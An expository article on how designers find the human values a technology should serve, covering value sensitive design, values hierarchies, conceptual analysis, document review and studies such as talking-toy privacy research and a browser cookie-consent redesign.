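# How Designers Find Out Which Human Values a Technology Should Serve: Conceptual Analysis, Document Review and Stakeholder Engagement

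## What it means to find the values a design should serve

Value elicitation means finding out which human values a technology should serve. The term covers any procedure that produces a list, description or ranking of values for a design, from a team's own reasoning to a survey of thousands of people. Engineers have long designed for efficiency and reliability. Since the 1990s, researchers in several fields have argued that designers should also design for moral values such as privacy, fairness and autonomy, and should consider them early, while the product is still easy to change.

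Hello Barbie, a talking doll from Mattel and ToyTalk, shows the difficulty on a small scale. It recorded what a child said and let parents play the recordings back on a website. In *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017) gave the doll and a talking dinosaur to nine parent-child pairs in the Seattle area and interviewed them, partly in separate rooms. Six of the children thought their parents could not hear what they told the toy unless the parents were nearby. One mother told her six-year-old son that everything he shared with the doll would end up on the computer, and asked whether that would make it fun. "That's pretty scary," he answered. The parents also disagreed with each other. One would have removed the recording function, while another thought it might show her what her daughter was going through.

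Newer toys run on the language models behind chatbots and can talk about almost anything. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews media for children, found that some of them listen all the time and all collect data on children. In December 2026 Amazon was removing many AI toys from its store and tightening its controls on new ones (Ulanoff, 2026). By then the toys had been on sale for some time. To learn earlier which values mattered, their makers could have reasoned about what adults owe a child who confides in a machine, read the studies of older talking toys, or asked families.

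### Values and their neighbours

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from value sensitive design, an approach that the computing researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. The earlier *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) used a wider definition that included anything a person or group considers important, with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. Interviewers and designers easily confuse "value" with several related words.

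| Term | Meaning | Example from the talking toy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something important to people in their lives, above all on moral grounds | Privacy: a child can confide in the toy without others listening in |
| Preference | A liking for one option over another, with no moral weight of its own | A child wishes the toy would laugh when tickled |
| Need | Something a person must have to use the toy or to fare well, whether or not the person wants it | A young child needs someone to show how the toy works |
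| Norm | A rule about what to do or avoid for the sake of a value | Do not record children who are unaware of the recording |
| Design requirement | A concrete property that the toy must have | A light comes on whenever the toy is recording |

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged six to eleven try out AI toys. One boy was disappointed that his toy did not react when he tickled its toes, which clearly expresses a preference. A girl's wish in the same sessions is harder to classify. She complained that the toy had no phone number and said it should have one "so it can talk to us whenever they want". This is a request for a feature, but it may reflect a wish for friendship, which most people consider a value. Preferences can therefore be evidence of values, provided that someone asks what the preference is about.

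Slides published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, contain a quick test for telling the two apart. The test is whether a property gives people some reason, even one that other reasons may outweigh, to respond favourably to the thing that has it. Being safe gives people such a reason to favour a car, but being red probably does not. The test works for easy cases like these but helps little with the phone number, because people would disagree about whether there is any reason to welcome a toy that can ring a child at all hours.

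The test also shows that the working definition is ambiguous between what people value and what they have reason to value. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, and that this does not make discrimination valuable. Van de Poel uses the word only for what people have reason to value, which they may not always value in fact. The working definition is good enough for most purposes if readers keep this distinction in mind, but how to get from one to the other is disputed.

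Van de Poel's values hierarchy arranges values, norms and design requirements from the general to the concrete. Designers can work down it, from privacy to a norm about recording and then to a warning light, or they can start with a requirement and ask what it is for. McReynolds and colleagues, for example, suggest that toy companies delete recordings after a fixed time, such as seven days. The norm behind this suggestion is that a company should not keep children's conversations longer than it must, and the value behind the norm is privacy. But nobody could have deduced the figure of seven days from the idea of privacy. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, describes moving between the levels as translation, and each translation leaves room for judgement.

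Values can be intrinsic, meaning good in themselves, like health, or instrumental, meaning good as a means to something else, like ease of use. Some are both. Parents, for example, may value a child's privacy for its own sake and also because it keeps strangers away. The distinction matters because an instrumental value can serve bad ends as well as good ones. In their 2003 paper, Friedman and colleagues note that a surveillance system can be very easy to use and damage privacy all the more, whereas a fair election by computer depends on a machine that every voter can operate. Hello Barbie's set-up was easy for parents, but it is doubtful that they gave informed consent, which requires that people understand what they are agreeing to. ToyTalk sent parents an email with a large orange button marked "I give permission", and most of them clicked through the consent screens quickly and without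 comment.

### Stakeholders, designers and the project itself

Designers who collect values have to decide whose values to collect. Value sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use or interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. With the toy, the child is a direct stakeholder, and so is a parent who opens the website. The indirect stakeholders are less obvious, but they can include the child's friends. Teresa Murray of the Public Interest Research Group, a US consumer organisation, listed "favorite friends" among the things that AI toys may record about a child, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). A company can therefore receive the name of a friend who has never touched the toy.

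One person may belong to both groups. While trying out the parents' website, a mother in the Hello Barbie study imagined her son using the doll to catch her saying something. She was a direct stakeholder as a listener and an indirect one as someone the doll might overhear. Design teams tend to forget indirect stakeholders. The computerised medical record is the standard example. Its designers often considered the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who worked with the system, but gave too little attention to the privacy of the patients whom the records describe.

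Designers also bring their own values to a project. Friedman and colleagues ask teams to distinguish stakeholder values from designer values, which individual designers hold personally or professionally, and from explicitly supported project values, which the project has openly adopted and can be judged against. Their example is UrbanSim, a large computer simulation of land use and transport. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed itself to representativeness, meaning even-handed treatment of the environment and other concerns such as economic development. The team scheduled regular design reviews to make sure that representativeness prevailed, without asking the designers to give up their convictions.

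Outsiders can also hold makers to the values they declare. For example, companies market AI toys as screen-free companions. But in sessions that Dangol and colleagues ran, the toys kept directing children to the manufacturer's mobile app, which two boys described as "advertising".

### Value sensitive design in outline

Value sensitive design began in research on human-computer interaction and has since spread to fields such as medical implants and energy. It asks designers to account for values throughout the design process and to treat them as criteria on a par with reliability and efficiency. The approach rests on the claim that design features make some values easier to realise and others harder, although the outcome also depends on how people use the product. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability in an organisation but makes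 privacy difficult. The literature is large, but Van de Poel finds few good examples in which a team has handled many values throughout a design process and someone has then systematically evaluated the result.

The approach has three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers think through whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. An empirical investigation studies the people and the setting, using any suitable social science method. A technical investigation examines how an existing product helps or hinders a value, or builds a new one to support it. For the toy, these might be an analysis of what privacy means for a child, a round of family interviews and a check on what the doll sends to its maker's servers. Teams are supposed to go back and forth between the three, and which should come first is an open question. Designers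 usually review documents as part of the conceptual investigation, where the 2017 survey directs them to the literature for definitions. Northeastern University's *Three Modes of Investigation*, a teaching text that calls this stage "value investigation", also brings in legal and policy expertise here. In 2003, however, Friedman and colleagues listed the collection of relevant documents among the empirical methods.

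### Four tasks under one name

"Elicitation" sounds like a single act. It covers four tasks, and a team can do one of them well while failing at another.

The first task is to list the values that might be at stake. In their 2003 paper, Friedman and colleagues list twelve that often come up in the design of computer systems, including privacy, trust, autonomy, informed consent and calmness. They warn that the list is incomplete. A toymaker, for example, would quickly find privacy and consent on it, but not play or friendship, which also matter a good deal in a toy.

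Someone then has to define the values. Van de Poel sets out three conceptions of privacy and shows that they lead to different designs for a health app, as they would for a toy. If privacy means secrecy, the toy should collect as little information as possible and delete it soon. If it means control over one's information, the toy needs settings that let people choose what to share, and the maker has to decide whether the child or the parent operates them. If it means contextual integrity, information should flow only where the norms of its original setting allow, so what a child tells a doll in confidence should not reach the rest of the family.

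Ranking values is a separate task from listing and defining them. Some parents in the Hello Barbie study wanted an alert when their child used certain words, and several worried about what the company did with the recordings. McReynolds and colleagues observe that a toy can send such alerts only if it records and processes what the child says. This is a value tension, in which serving one value makes it harder to serve another, and even a complete, carefully defined list does not resolve it. Ranking also goes wrong if the values have not been defined first. Two parents may both rank privacy highest and still want different toys, because one is thinking of privacy from the company and the other of privacy from the child's classmates.

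The last step is justification, which means giving reasons why a value, as defined and ranked, should guide the design. All nine parents said that the toys should have parental controls. Their agreement is good evidence of what these parents want, but it does not establish that a toy should let a parent listen to a ten-year-old's confidences. Dangol and colleagues gave children an unfinished comic in which a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself confronting the toy and then throwing it in the trash. A girl thought the toy should apologise and decided not to tell it any more secrets. The justification should take account of these reactions, and of a parent's reasons for wanting to know that a child is in trouble. Van de Poel holds that designers should not take stakeholders' values at face value, but also that designers and their clients should not decide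 alone which values count. The proposed remedy is for all of them to weigh the reasons together.

Designers have three main ways to find the values a technology should serve. Conceptual analysis finds and defines values by reasoning about the technology, the people it affects and the moral concepts involved, without new data. The choice of ethical theory matters because different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, as *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes. Document review finds values in existing texts, such as studies of similar products, laws, professional codes and records of public debate. Stakeholder engagement finds them by asking, observing or working with the people affected, using methods that range from long interviews to mass surveys.

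Each method may do well at one task and badly at another. A philosopher can define a child's privacy more precisely than any family is likely to, but never learn how much children resent a toy that will not stop talking. One boy in the 2025 play sessions said that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". His complaint identifies a value that a desk analysis could easily have missed, but it does not settle how much that value should weigh against the others. A children's privacy law can give designers a ready-made reason to limit what a toy records, but it will omit whatever its drafters did not foresee.

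## Conceptual analysis: finding values by reasoning

Conceptual analysis doesn't require participants or a finished product, so a team can begin while the technology is still an idea. The team can also consider people nobody could interview, such as those who will live with the technology decades from now. The drawback is that the outcome depends heavily on who does the reasoning.

### Listing harms and benefits

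The analyst starts by imagining the technology in wide use, because many moral problems appear only at that scale. Take an app that assigns restaurant deliveries to bicycle couriers and handles their contracts and pay. For one courier it may mean a flexible job, but once most couriers in a city depend on it, its rules for assigning work determine how they ride, when they rest and how much they earn.

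Designers next work out whom the technology affects. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026), a guide for apps that use a person's position, lets a team start from a value, a technology or a context of use. The team then goes through the direct and indirect stakeholders systematically and lists the benefits and harms for each group. Because such lists can keep growing, the textbook chapter *Designing for Values* advises teams to separate two groups only if they differ in what they value. "Early adopters" and "late adopters" of a product, for example, stay together unless the difference matters for the design. A team can also start from a value or an argument and ask which group would raise it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says there is no formula for identifying indirect stakeholders, but suggests asking who has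 little say in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm and who might benefit in ways nobody intended.

Some teams record the results in an ethical matrix. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI systems, describes a version with a row for each affected group, a column for each problematic behaviour or design choice, and the harms in the cells. For the courier app, the cell for "couriers" and "automatic job assignment" might contain exhaustion, and the cell for "pedestrians" and "bonuses for fast delivery" might contain injuries. The analyst then identifies the value at stake by asking what makes each entry good or bad. Exhaustion is bad because it damages couriers' health, and if they risk losing the next job by refusing one, it also involves a harm to their autonomy.

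Considering the groups one by one can reveal a harm that designers had overlooked in their enthusiasm for the product. Friedman and colleagues (2003) describe a large screen that gives people in windowless offices a live view of the plaza outside. The researchers hoped it would improve the workers' health, mood and creativity. At the conceptual stage, they realised that people crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it. This made privacy one of the values at stake, and the team later surveyed and interviewed people in the plaza as well as the office workers.

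### Defining a value and testing the definition

If a team names a value without defining it, members can understand it differently. Van de Poel distinguishes two steps that remove this vagueness. Conceptualisation clarifies what the value means, largely independently of the product. Specification then works out what the value requires of the particular product in its setting.

Trust shows why the first step matters. A US advisory board on computing used the word for systems that perform as expected, meaning that they are correct, secure and reliable. Friedman and colleagues reserve it for relationships between people. In their view, people trust when they believe that others who could harm them would not. To trust well, people have to judge how much harm they risk, how much goodwill the others have toward them, and whether a harm that occurs falls outside the relationship of trust. A team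 using the first definition would test an online shop's software for faults, while a team using the second would also want to help customers judge the seller.

How abstractly an analyst defines a value also affects what the analysis finds. Friedman and colleagues hold that people everywhere share certain values but realise them differently. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo had no separate rooms, but they had conventions that protected some privacy. An analyst who defines privacy through walls and doors will conclude that some cultures lack it, while one who defines it very broadly will find it everywhere and learn little about what to build.

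Analysts can test a definition by applying it to an imagined case and seeing what follows. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) propose this as a standard method for research on human-computer interaction. They call a concept weak if it permits absurd conclusions, and they test value sensitive design's concept of a stakeholder. If a stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it, then the owners of for-profit prisons qualify for a place in the design process whenever a system affects their business. Ajmani and colleagues object that the definition gives no reason to exclude these owners, though they don't accuse researchers of inviting them.

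Proponents of the method acknowledge that it cannot show that the intuitions it starts from are true. Ajmani and colleagues follow the philosopher John Norton, who regards a thought experiment as an argument that brings out hidden consequences of what we already accept. If everyone involved shares a mistaken intuition, careful reasoning will carry the mistake into the design.

### From animal welfare to the size of a cage

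Once designers have defined a value, they can use Van de Poel's hierarchy to translate it into norms and then into design requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports an example from his lecture on housing for laying hens. In his example, the value of animal welfare leads to two norms: hens should have enough living space, and they should have laying nests. The norm about space becomes two measurable requirements, at least 450 square centimetres of floor for each hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

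An engineer can measure whether a cage meets those requirements, but the idea of animal welfare doesn't by itself show that 450 square centimetres, considerably less than a sheet of A4 paper, is enough. That depends partly on facts about hens and partly on what welfare means. One conception equates welfare with meeting the needs an animal has in natural conditions, which would include nesting. Another defines it by how the animal feels, perhaps assessed by measuring stress, and could lead to a different cage. The Delft Design for Values Institute's report on the lecture objects that the usual three-level diagram has no place for this choice, and proposes a fourth level for the conception of the value. The objection seems right, because the choice of conception can change every level below it.

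The same steps work for software. IoF2020 starts from autonomy and derives the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions. It then derives three requirements from that norm: always show the available options, give information about each, and set out the pros and cons. Engineers already reason this way about safety. The rule that a bridge must hold five times its expected load is a norm in Van de Poel's sense, because engineers can still build the bridge in several ways.

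Different stakeholders may build very different hierarchies for the same product. Van de Poel suggested also using these hierarchies to see whether people disagree about the conception of a value, a norm, a requirement or a trade-off. Two critics of a hen house might share a conception of welfare and differ only about how many square centimetres each hen should have, which is much easier to settle than whether a hen's feelings matter.

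An audience member at the lecture asked whether someone who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said that the approach did not cover it. The hierarchy starts from a product that someone has already decided to make, and a careful chain of norms and requirements may make that product seem more respectable than it is. The audience also pointed out that efficient light bulbs saved less energy than expected, even though they met their requirements, because people installed more lamps in more places.

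### Informed consent in the web browser

An instructive early case of conceptual analysis concerns cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores on a visitor's computer through the browser and can read later. Cookies let a shop remember a basket of goods and let advertisers follow people from site to site. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the one whose site is being visited. Around 2000, Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build a browser that obtained informed consent for cookies.

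They first worked out what informed consent is, drawing on sources such as the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human beings. They divided the concept into five components:

- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms that they can reasonably expect.
- **Comprehension:** the person interprets that information correctly.
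- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the decision.
- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- **Agreement:** the person has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

The team then judged the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against these criteria at each stage of their development from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible, letting users inspect their contents, and offering more ways to refuse them. But users still did not learn how a particular cookie might help or harm them. Anyone who wanted to refuse third-party cookies in Internet Explorer had to decline them one at a time. As in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without notifying the user. The browsers could alert users when a site was about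 to store a cookie, but not when it was about to use one, or for what purpose.

The team reached these findings by comparing software with a definition, and could hardly have reached them by asking the public. In a 2000 Harris poll, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to get their consent before collecting personal information. This shows that consent mattered to people, but an engineer could not learn from it which part of consent is missing.

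The researchers then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red for third parties and green for the rest. Clicking on an entry opened information about that cookie and the controls for managing it. Evaluations during this work led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which means that a browser should obtain consent without unduly diverting people from what they are doing. People who face constant requests about trivial matters may have stopped paying attention by the time an important one arrives. If the requests become intolerable, people accept or refuse them all automatically.

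The original five components came from a tradition in which a researcher asks a volunteer about one study, whereas a person browsing the web might face dozens of such decisions in an hour. A browser that stopped to explain every cookie could satisfy all five on paper and still undermine consent in practice. The team added the sixth criterion only after the empirical work, although in hindsight it seems deducible, since people who have stopped reading no longer comprehend. The parents who clicked through Hello Barbie's consent screens behaved much as this criterion would predict.

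### Twelve values with ethical import

A team cannot give this depth of analysis to everything that matters to anybody. Friedman and colleagues' list of twelve covers values "with ethical import", which they believe have a special claim on a project's time and money.

| Value | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess something, use it, manage it, earn from it and pass it on |
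| Privacy | A person's claim to decide what others may learn about them |
| Freedom from bias | No systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use the technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will and suffer betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in pursuit of one's own goals |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands the matter |
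| Accountability | Others can trace an action to the person or institution behind it |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are, through continuity and change |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations |

The list is a product of conceptual analysis. The first nine values rest largely on deontological theories of ethics, which judge actions by duties and rights, and consequentialist theories, which judge them by their results. Friedman and colleagues added identity, calmness and sustainability because they are relevant to computer systems. Some of the values overlap. For instance, informed consent partly serves to protect privacy, but the two are listed separately because each has its own research literature.

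The list works best as a set of prompts. A team can ask whether the product affects each value and, where it does, use existing definitions and studies instead of starting from scratch. The list does not rank the values, and a value missing from it may still matter. Christopher Le Dantec, a researcher in human-computer interaction, has objected that such a list can determine in advance which values designers notice. But a list also reminds people of values they would not have thought of themselves. Students who reasoned without one, for example, overlooked environmental sustainability.

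### Three ethical theories as questions

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) reports the largest test of conceptual analysis, in which 71 master's students looked for the values at stake in three products. Twelve analysed an app for bicycle couriers, based on the delivery company Foodora. Another 24 analysed a fictitious smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. The remaining 35, in 18 teams, analysed a real telemedicine platform that refers patients to recommended doctors, after the head of the start-up had presented it to them.

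The students received six hours of teaching on three ethical theories and then answered a question drawn from each. Under utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, the right action is the one that produces the greatest good for the greatest number, so the students listed benefits and harms for stakeholders. Virtue ethics is about character, so they considered which virtues or vices the product might encourage. For deontology, they looked for personal maxims (rules of conduct they considered universally important) that the product might undermine or ought to support. They named the value behind each answer and proposed a product feature to take account of it. The questions belong to a design method that Spiekermann developed and that informed the IEEE 7000 standard, so the researchers had a stake in the result.

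The exercise produced 1,264 ideas about values or virtues. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, the researchers' earlier paper on the experiment, attributes 583 of them to the utilitarian question, 386 to virtue ethics and 295 to deontology. After Bednar and Spiekermann removed ideas that the same person or team had already written in an earlier task, the 54 individuals and teams had an average of 9.3 new ideas each from utilitarianism, 5.9 from virtue ethics and 2.5 from deontology. In total, about 500 of the 583 utilitarian ideas were new, compared with about 135 of the 295 deontological ones. The deontological question always came last, after the students had used up the obvious answers, so these figures cannot show that thinking about duties is less productive.

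A better reason for using several theories is that they also led to different kinds of ideas. The researchers sorted everything the students had written under 272 labels. Of these, 187 named values or virtues, and the rest covered product features, people's characteristics and abilities, and emotions. Forty-seven of the 187 were virtues, and the others were intrinsic values such as freedom and health or instrumental ones such as accuracy and transparency. The virtue question alone uncovered 44 of the 47 virtues. It led students to worry that patients who can always reach a doctor online will become impatient, and that doctors will become jealous of colleagues who rank above them on the platform. For the teddy bear, students asked how courageous a child will be without a digital friend that has always been there. A list of harms and benefits would probably have missed these slow effects on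 character. Deontology added a few values that the other two theories had not, including self-care.

About half of the 1,264 ideas concerned values of individuals, such as free time and control. Economic values made up 13.7 per cent, social values such as family and human contact 10.5 per cent, and technical values 4.7 per cent. Environmental values accounted for only 1.1 per cent. The only environmental value the students found was a greener city, where bicycles replace motor vehicles for deliveries. No student mentioned the electronic waste from a discarded smart toy or the emissions from the AI functions they wanted to build in.

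Bednar and Spiekermann cannot say whether their instructions or the theories caused this gap. The instructions may be part of the reason, because all three questions directed the students' attention to people. *Designing for Values* notes that analysts commonly count animals and ecosystems among the stakeholders. If the students had filled in a matrix with a row for the local environment, they would at least have seen when they left that row empty.

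Comparing the students' ideas with published AI guidelines suggests gaps in both. A survey of such guidelines had found eleven common themes, including privacy, fairness, transparency and sustainability. The students thought of many values that do not clearly fit any of these themes, such as patience, courage and tactfulness. But reading the list of themes would have reminded them of sustainability.

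Naming the value behind an idea was difficult. Some students attached several values to one idea, and others paired a very general value with a very specific one. Two coders independently sorted the ideas for the courier app and the teddy bear. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.65 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. That is respectable for such work, but it means that two careful people can see different values in the same worry about a toy.

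### A comparison with ordinary product planning

Before they learned any ethical theory, the same students had drawn up a product roadmap, a tool many companies use to plan future features. They considered technical developments, competitors and what customers might need. The table shows averages for each person or team. The second column counts only value ideas that were not in the roadmap.

| Average per person or team | Product roadmap | Three ethical questions |
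|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |

None of the roadmaps mentioned a possible adverse effect of any of the three products. The researchers had expected the roadmaps to show less concern about harm, but not to leave it out entirely. More than 60 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps were technical, such as ease of use and security. Answers to the ethical questions included 541 possible adverse effects across the three products, among them exhaustion and a feeling of powerlessness.

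These differences are large, but the study's design makes them hard to interpret. All the students did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better when they reached the ethical questions. They also went over it three times in the ethical task and only once in the roadmap. Above all, the students were asked for harms in the utilitarian question but not in the roadmap task. The zero therefore shows that planners may not mention harm unless somebody asks, which is a useful warning to companies that rely on roadmaps. The study does not show that planners need ethical theories to answer, because testing that would have required another group of students, with no training in ethics, and a plain request to list what could go wrong.

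The participants were students, and experienced product managers might have done better or worse. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not check whether the ideas were right. They measured how many ideas there were, how many classes they covered and how rare they were, but did not ask couriers, parents or doctors which of the predicted harms were likely or serious. The count gives the idea that a talking bear could make a child less courageous the same weight as the idea that it could pass on the child's recordings. The originality score rewards rare ideas, which may be rare because they are far-fetched. Bednar and Spiekermann reply that every value idea is potentially relevant to the later steps of a project. That is a fair defence of a first brainstorm if a later step sorts the ideas.

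### Limits of the analyst's imagination

Reasoning is most useful when asking people would be slow, produce vague answers or be impossible. The researchers in the cookie project could analyze consent more thoroughly than most users would in an interview. The privacy of the people on the plaza became a concern because somebody thought about who else the technology affected. Anyone who wants to include the interests of future generations has to reason on their behalf. This calls for more caution because nobody can correct the analyst.

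An analyst's background limits how well they can reason about the values of people who are alive and could be consulted. To enroll, the students in Vienna needed at least 700 hours of training in computer science and 1,500 in business or economics. This training prepared them well to think about efficiency and security, but less well to work out what a courier notices in the tenth hour of a shift or why a patient might hide a symptom from a doctor on a video call.

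A sound definition can mislead in the same way. Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. An analyst who defined privacy as control over personal information would have concluded that the camera did no harm when it was switched off. Van de Poel writes that people experienced the device as an intrusion even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy of space as well as privacy of information. An analyst who had never sat opposite someone wearing the device would not have discovered this by reasoning more carefully.

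### Reasoning with generative AI

If designers miss harms because they cannot imagine them, a language model seems an obvious remedy, since it can produce a hundred possible harms in a minute. Many designers already use one. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) watched 18 professional designers work with these tools. Each chose one value from a list of ten based partly on Friedman's work, then had 20 minutes to sketch an AI product that would support designers three years from now. They could use ChatGPT, Claude or any similar tool they knew, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then interviewed them.

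Most of the designers chose efficiency, a value that is not among Friedman's twelve. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues attribute this to the AI tools, which handle efficiency fluently and may have shaped what designers consider possible. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group working without AI. One designer who chose efficiency cited tight deadlines and badly allocated resources at work, which would be reason enough to choose it even without AI.

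The evidence that participants deferred to the AI is stronger. Thirteen of the 18 accepted its ideas early on, apparently because the suggestions sounded expert and seemed to match the value they had chosen. One said afterwards that the ideas had created "a false sense that I had thoroughly explored the solution space". Another accepted the first coherent answer, then questioned it and found problems they had missed. A better model would probably not fix this, because more convincing suggestions are even easier to accept.

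The tools did help some designers with definitions. Sixteen of the 18 found it hard to turn their value into anything concrete, and explaining it to a machine forced them to be specific. One designer began with creativity and, after rewording the request several times, realised they meant the ability to make unexpected connections between distant ideas. The designers also recognised harm more readily than they could describe success. One sensed that the AI's proposals gave users only an appearance of choice but could not say exactly why. This gives some support to the usual order of conceptual analysis, in which people list harms before naming values.

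The finished sketches had gaps that their creators did not mention. The sketch of a product meant to support autonomy showed no way for users to overrule it. Another sketch, of a product that would measure the sustainability of other products, left out the computing this would require. The students in Vienna had made the same kind of omission. The researchers in this study acknowledge that the instruction to concentrate on a single value may have contributed to the gaps in the sketches.

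Regular use of these tools may also affect the person doing the reasoning. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. If this effect extends to designers at work, a team that asks a chatbot what matters to the public may give the public less weight for a while.

Other researchers give the model a narrower task. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), language models write stories about a future medical system, and human readers identify the harms. The evaluation measured how many categories of harm the readers covered. It deliberately did not assess whether the harms were correct or severe, so it leaves open the same question as the experiment in Vienna. *ECHO* combines language models with judgements from many human participants,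 on the grounds that models alone cannot capture what affected people have lived through.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that designers can use at this stage. AHA! generates examples of how a planned AI system might harm particular groups, and ExploreGen proposes possible uses and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Two other tools draw on past events. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles. Farsight uses the instructions a developer is writing for an AI application to find reports of similar incidents, so the developer sees real failures alongside imagined ones.

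## Document review: finding values in earlier studies, rules and public debate

Analysts can use other texts besides reports of past incidents to correct what they have imagined. Like conceptual analysis, document review needs no participants, and it can cover more people and more years than a team could reach by interview. Designers use it often but rarely explain how. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) examined 17 projects that had carried out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Some teams had taken values from studies of earlier technologies or from content analysis, but Winkler and Spiekermann could not work out how any of the 17 had arrived at its definitions.

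### What each kind of document is evidence of

Studies of similar technologies show what went wrong with them or what mattered to the people who encountered them. A company that plans to install smart electricity meters, which send readings to the network operator automatically, can read how households elsewhere reacted to them. Reading such studies is the closest that document review comes to asking people directly, but the participants were talking about a different product.

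Laws and ethical guidelines show what institutions endorse. A value with legal backing can also stop a project. The Dutch parliament, senate and consumer body argued from 2006 to 2011 over compulsory smart meters and the privacy of household data, as Milchram, Hillerbrand and colleagues (2018) recount in *Energy Justice and Smart Grid Systems*. The meters eventually became voluntary.

Guidelines carry less force than laws and are much easier to write. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73 and sustainability in only 14, and the same word often carried different requirements in different documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), by Corrêa and colleagues, reviewed 200 guidelines and found 17 principles. The larger number of guidelines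 is weak evidence that more people hold these values, because most came from Europe and North America and later drafters could copy earlier ones.

A project's own documents, such as funding applications and specifications, show what its makers intend. Friedman and colleagues note that the values a project openly supports are sometimes tied to its funding. The values a team declares may also differ from those it expresses in discussion. Chopra (2025), in *Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods*, calls this mismatch the "value expression gap" and built software that looks for it by comparing spoken sentences with examples of how people express each value. Designers can therefore use meeting minutes or transcripts to check a mission statement.

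News reports, hearings and consultations show what people publicly disagree about. *Contested Technologies and Design for Values* (Dignum, Correljé and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 per cent of the individual Dutch respondents to an EU consultation that closed in March 2013 wanted no shale gas development anywhere in Europe. This is good evidence of a controversy but weaker evidence of Dutch public opinion, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a consultation.

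### Searching, selecting and stopping

Designers reviewing earlier studies first choose a comparison technology. In *Moral Values as Factors for Social Acceptance of Smart Grid Technologies*, Milchram, van de Kaa and colleagues (2018) examined which values affect whether people accept smart grids, electricity networks that use digital communication to balance supply and demand. Their literature search covered the whole family of products, including smart meters, smart homes and home energy management.

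The researchers combined these names with "acceptance", "acceptability" and "adoption", but left out the word "values" because an early look at the literature had shown that authors often discuss privacy or fairness without calling them values. Two databases returned 706 articles, or 532 without duplicates. The researchers read the abstracts and kept 103, dropping articles that dealt only with technical issues or did not report an empirical study. Forty-nine of the 103 reported moral values.

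Privacy appeared in 24 of the 49 articles, environmental sustainability in 22, data security in 15, and trust and control in 14 each. The details are more useful to a designer than the counts. Most of the articles on control described people's fear that a device or an energy company would run their home, but one study found that a sense of control made people more willing to accept an automated tariff. Under that tariff, the room temperature could shift by only one degree, and residents could override the system.

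The search terms also affected the results. Researchers who study acceptance mostly question potential customers, and only seven of the 49 articles reported the values of anyone else, such as office workers or companies. A team interested in indirect stakeholders would need different terms.

A database search ends when the reviewer reaches the end of the results. Dignum and colleagues instead followed references from one document to the next and stopped when the arguments began to repeat, a point researchers call saturation. Saturation shows that more sources of the same kind are unlikely to add much, but other kinds may still contain new values. For example, if every document comes from an organisation with a press office, the arguments will start to repeat before the review includes the views of people who live near the drilling site.

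### Coding a passage

Coding means labelling passages, in this case with the names of values. Researchers write a coding manual to keep the labels consistent. In the manuals Friedman and colleagues describe, each entry has a label, a definition and up to three sample passages. The entries come partly from the texts and partly from earlier thinking about the subject. The manual for their study of the camera over the plaza was 36 pages long. It separates privacy from property, for example, because some people who objected to the camera felt they owned their image.

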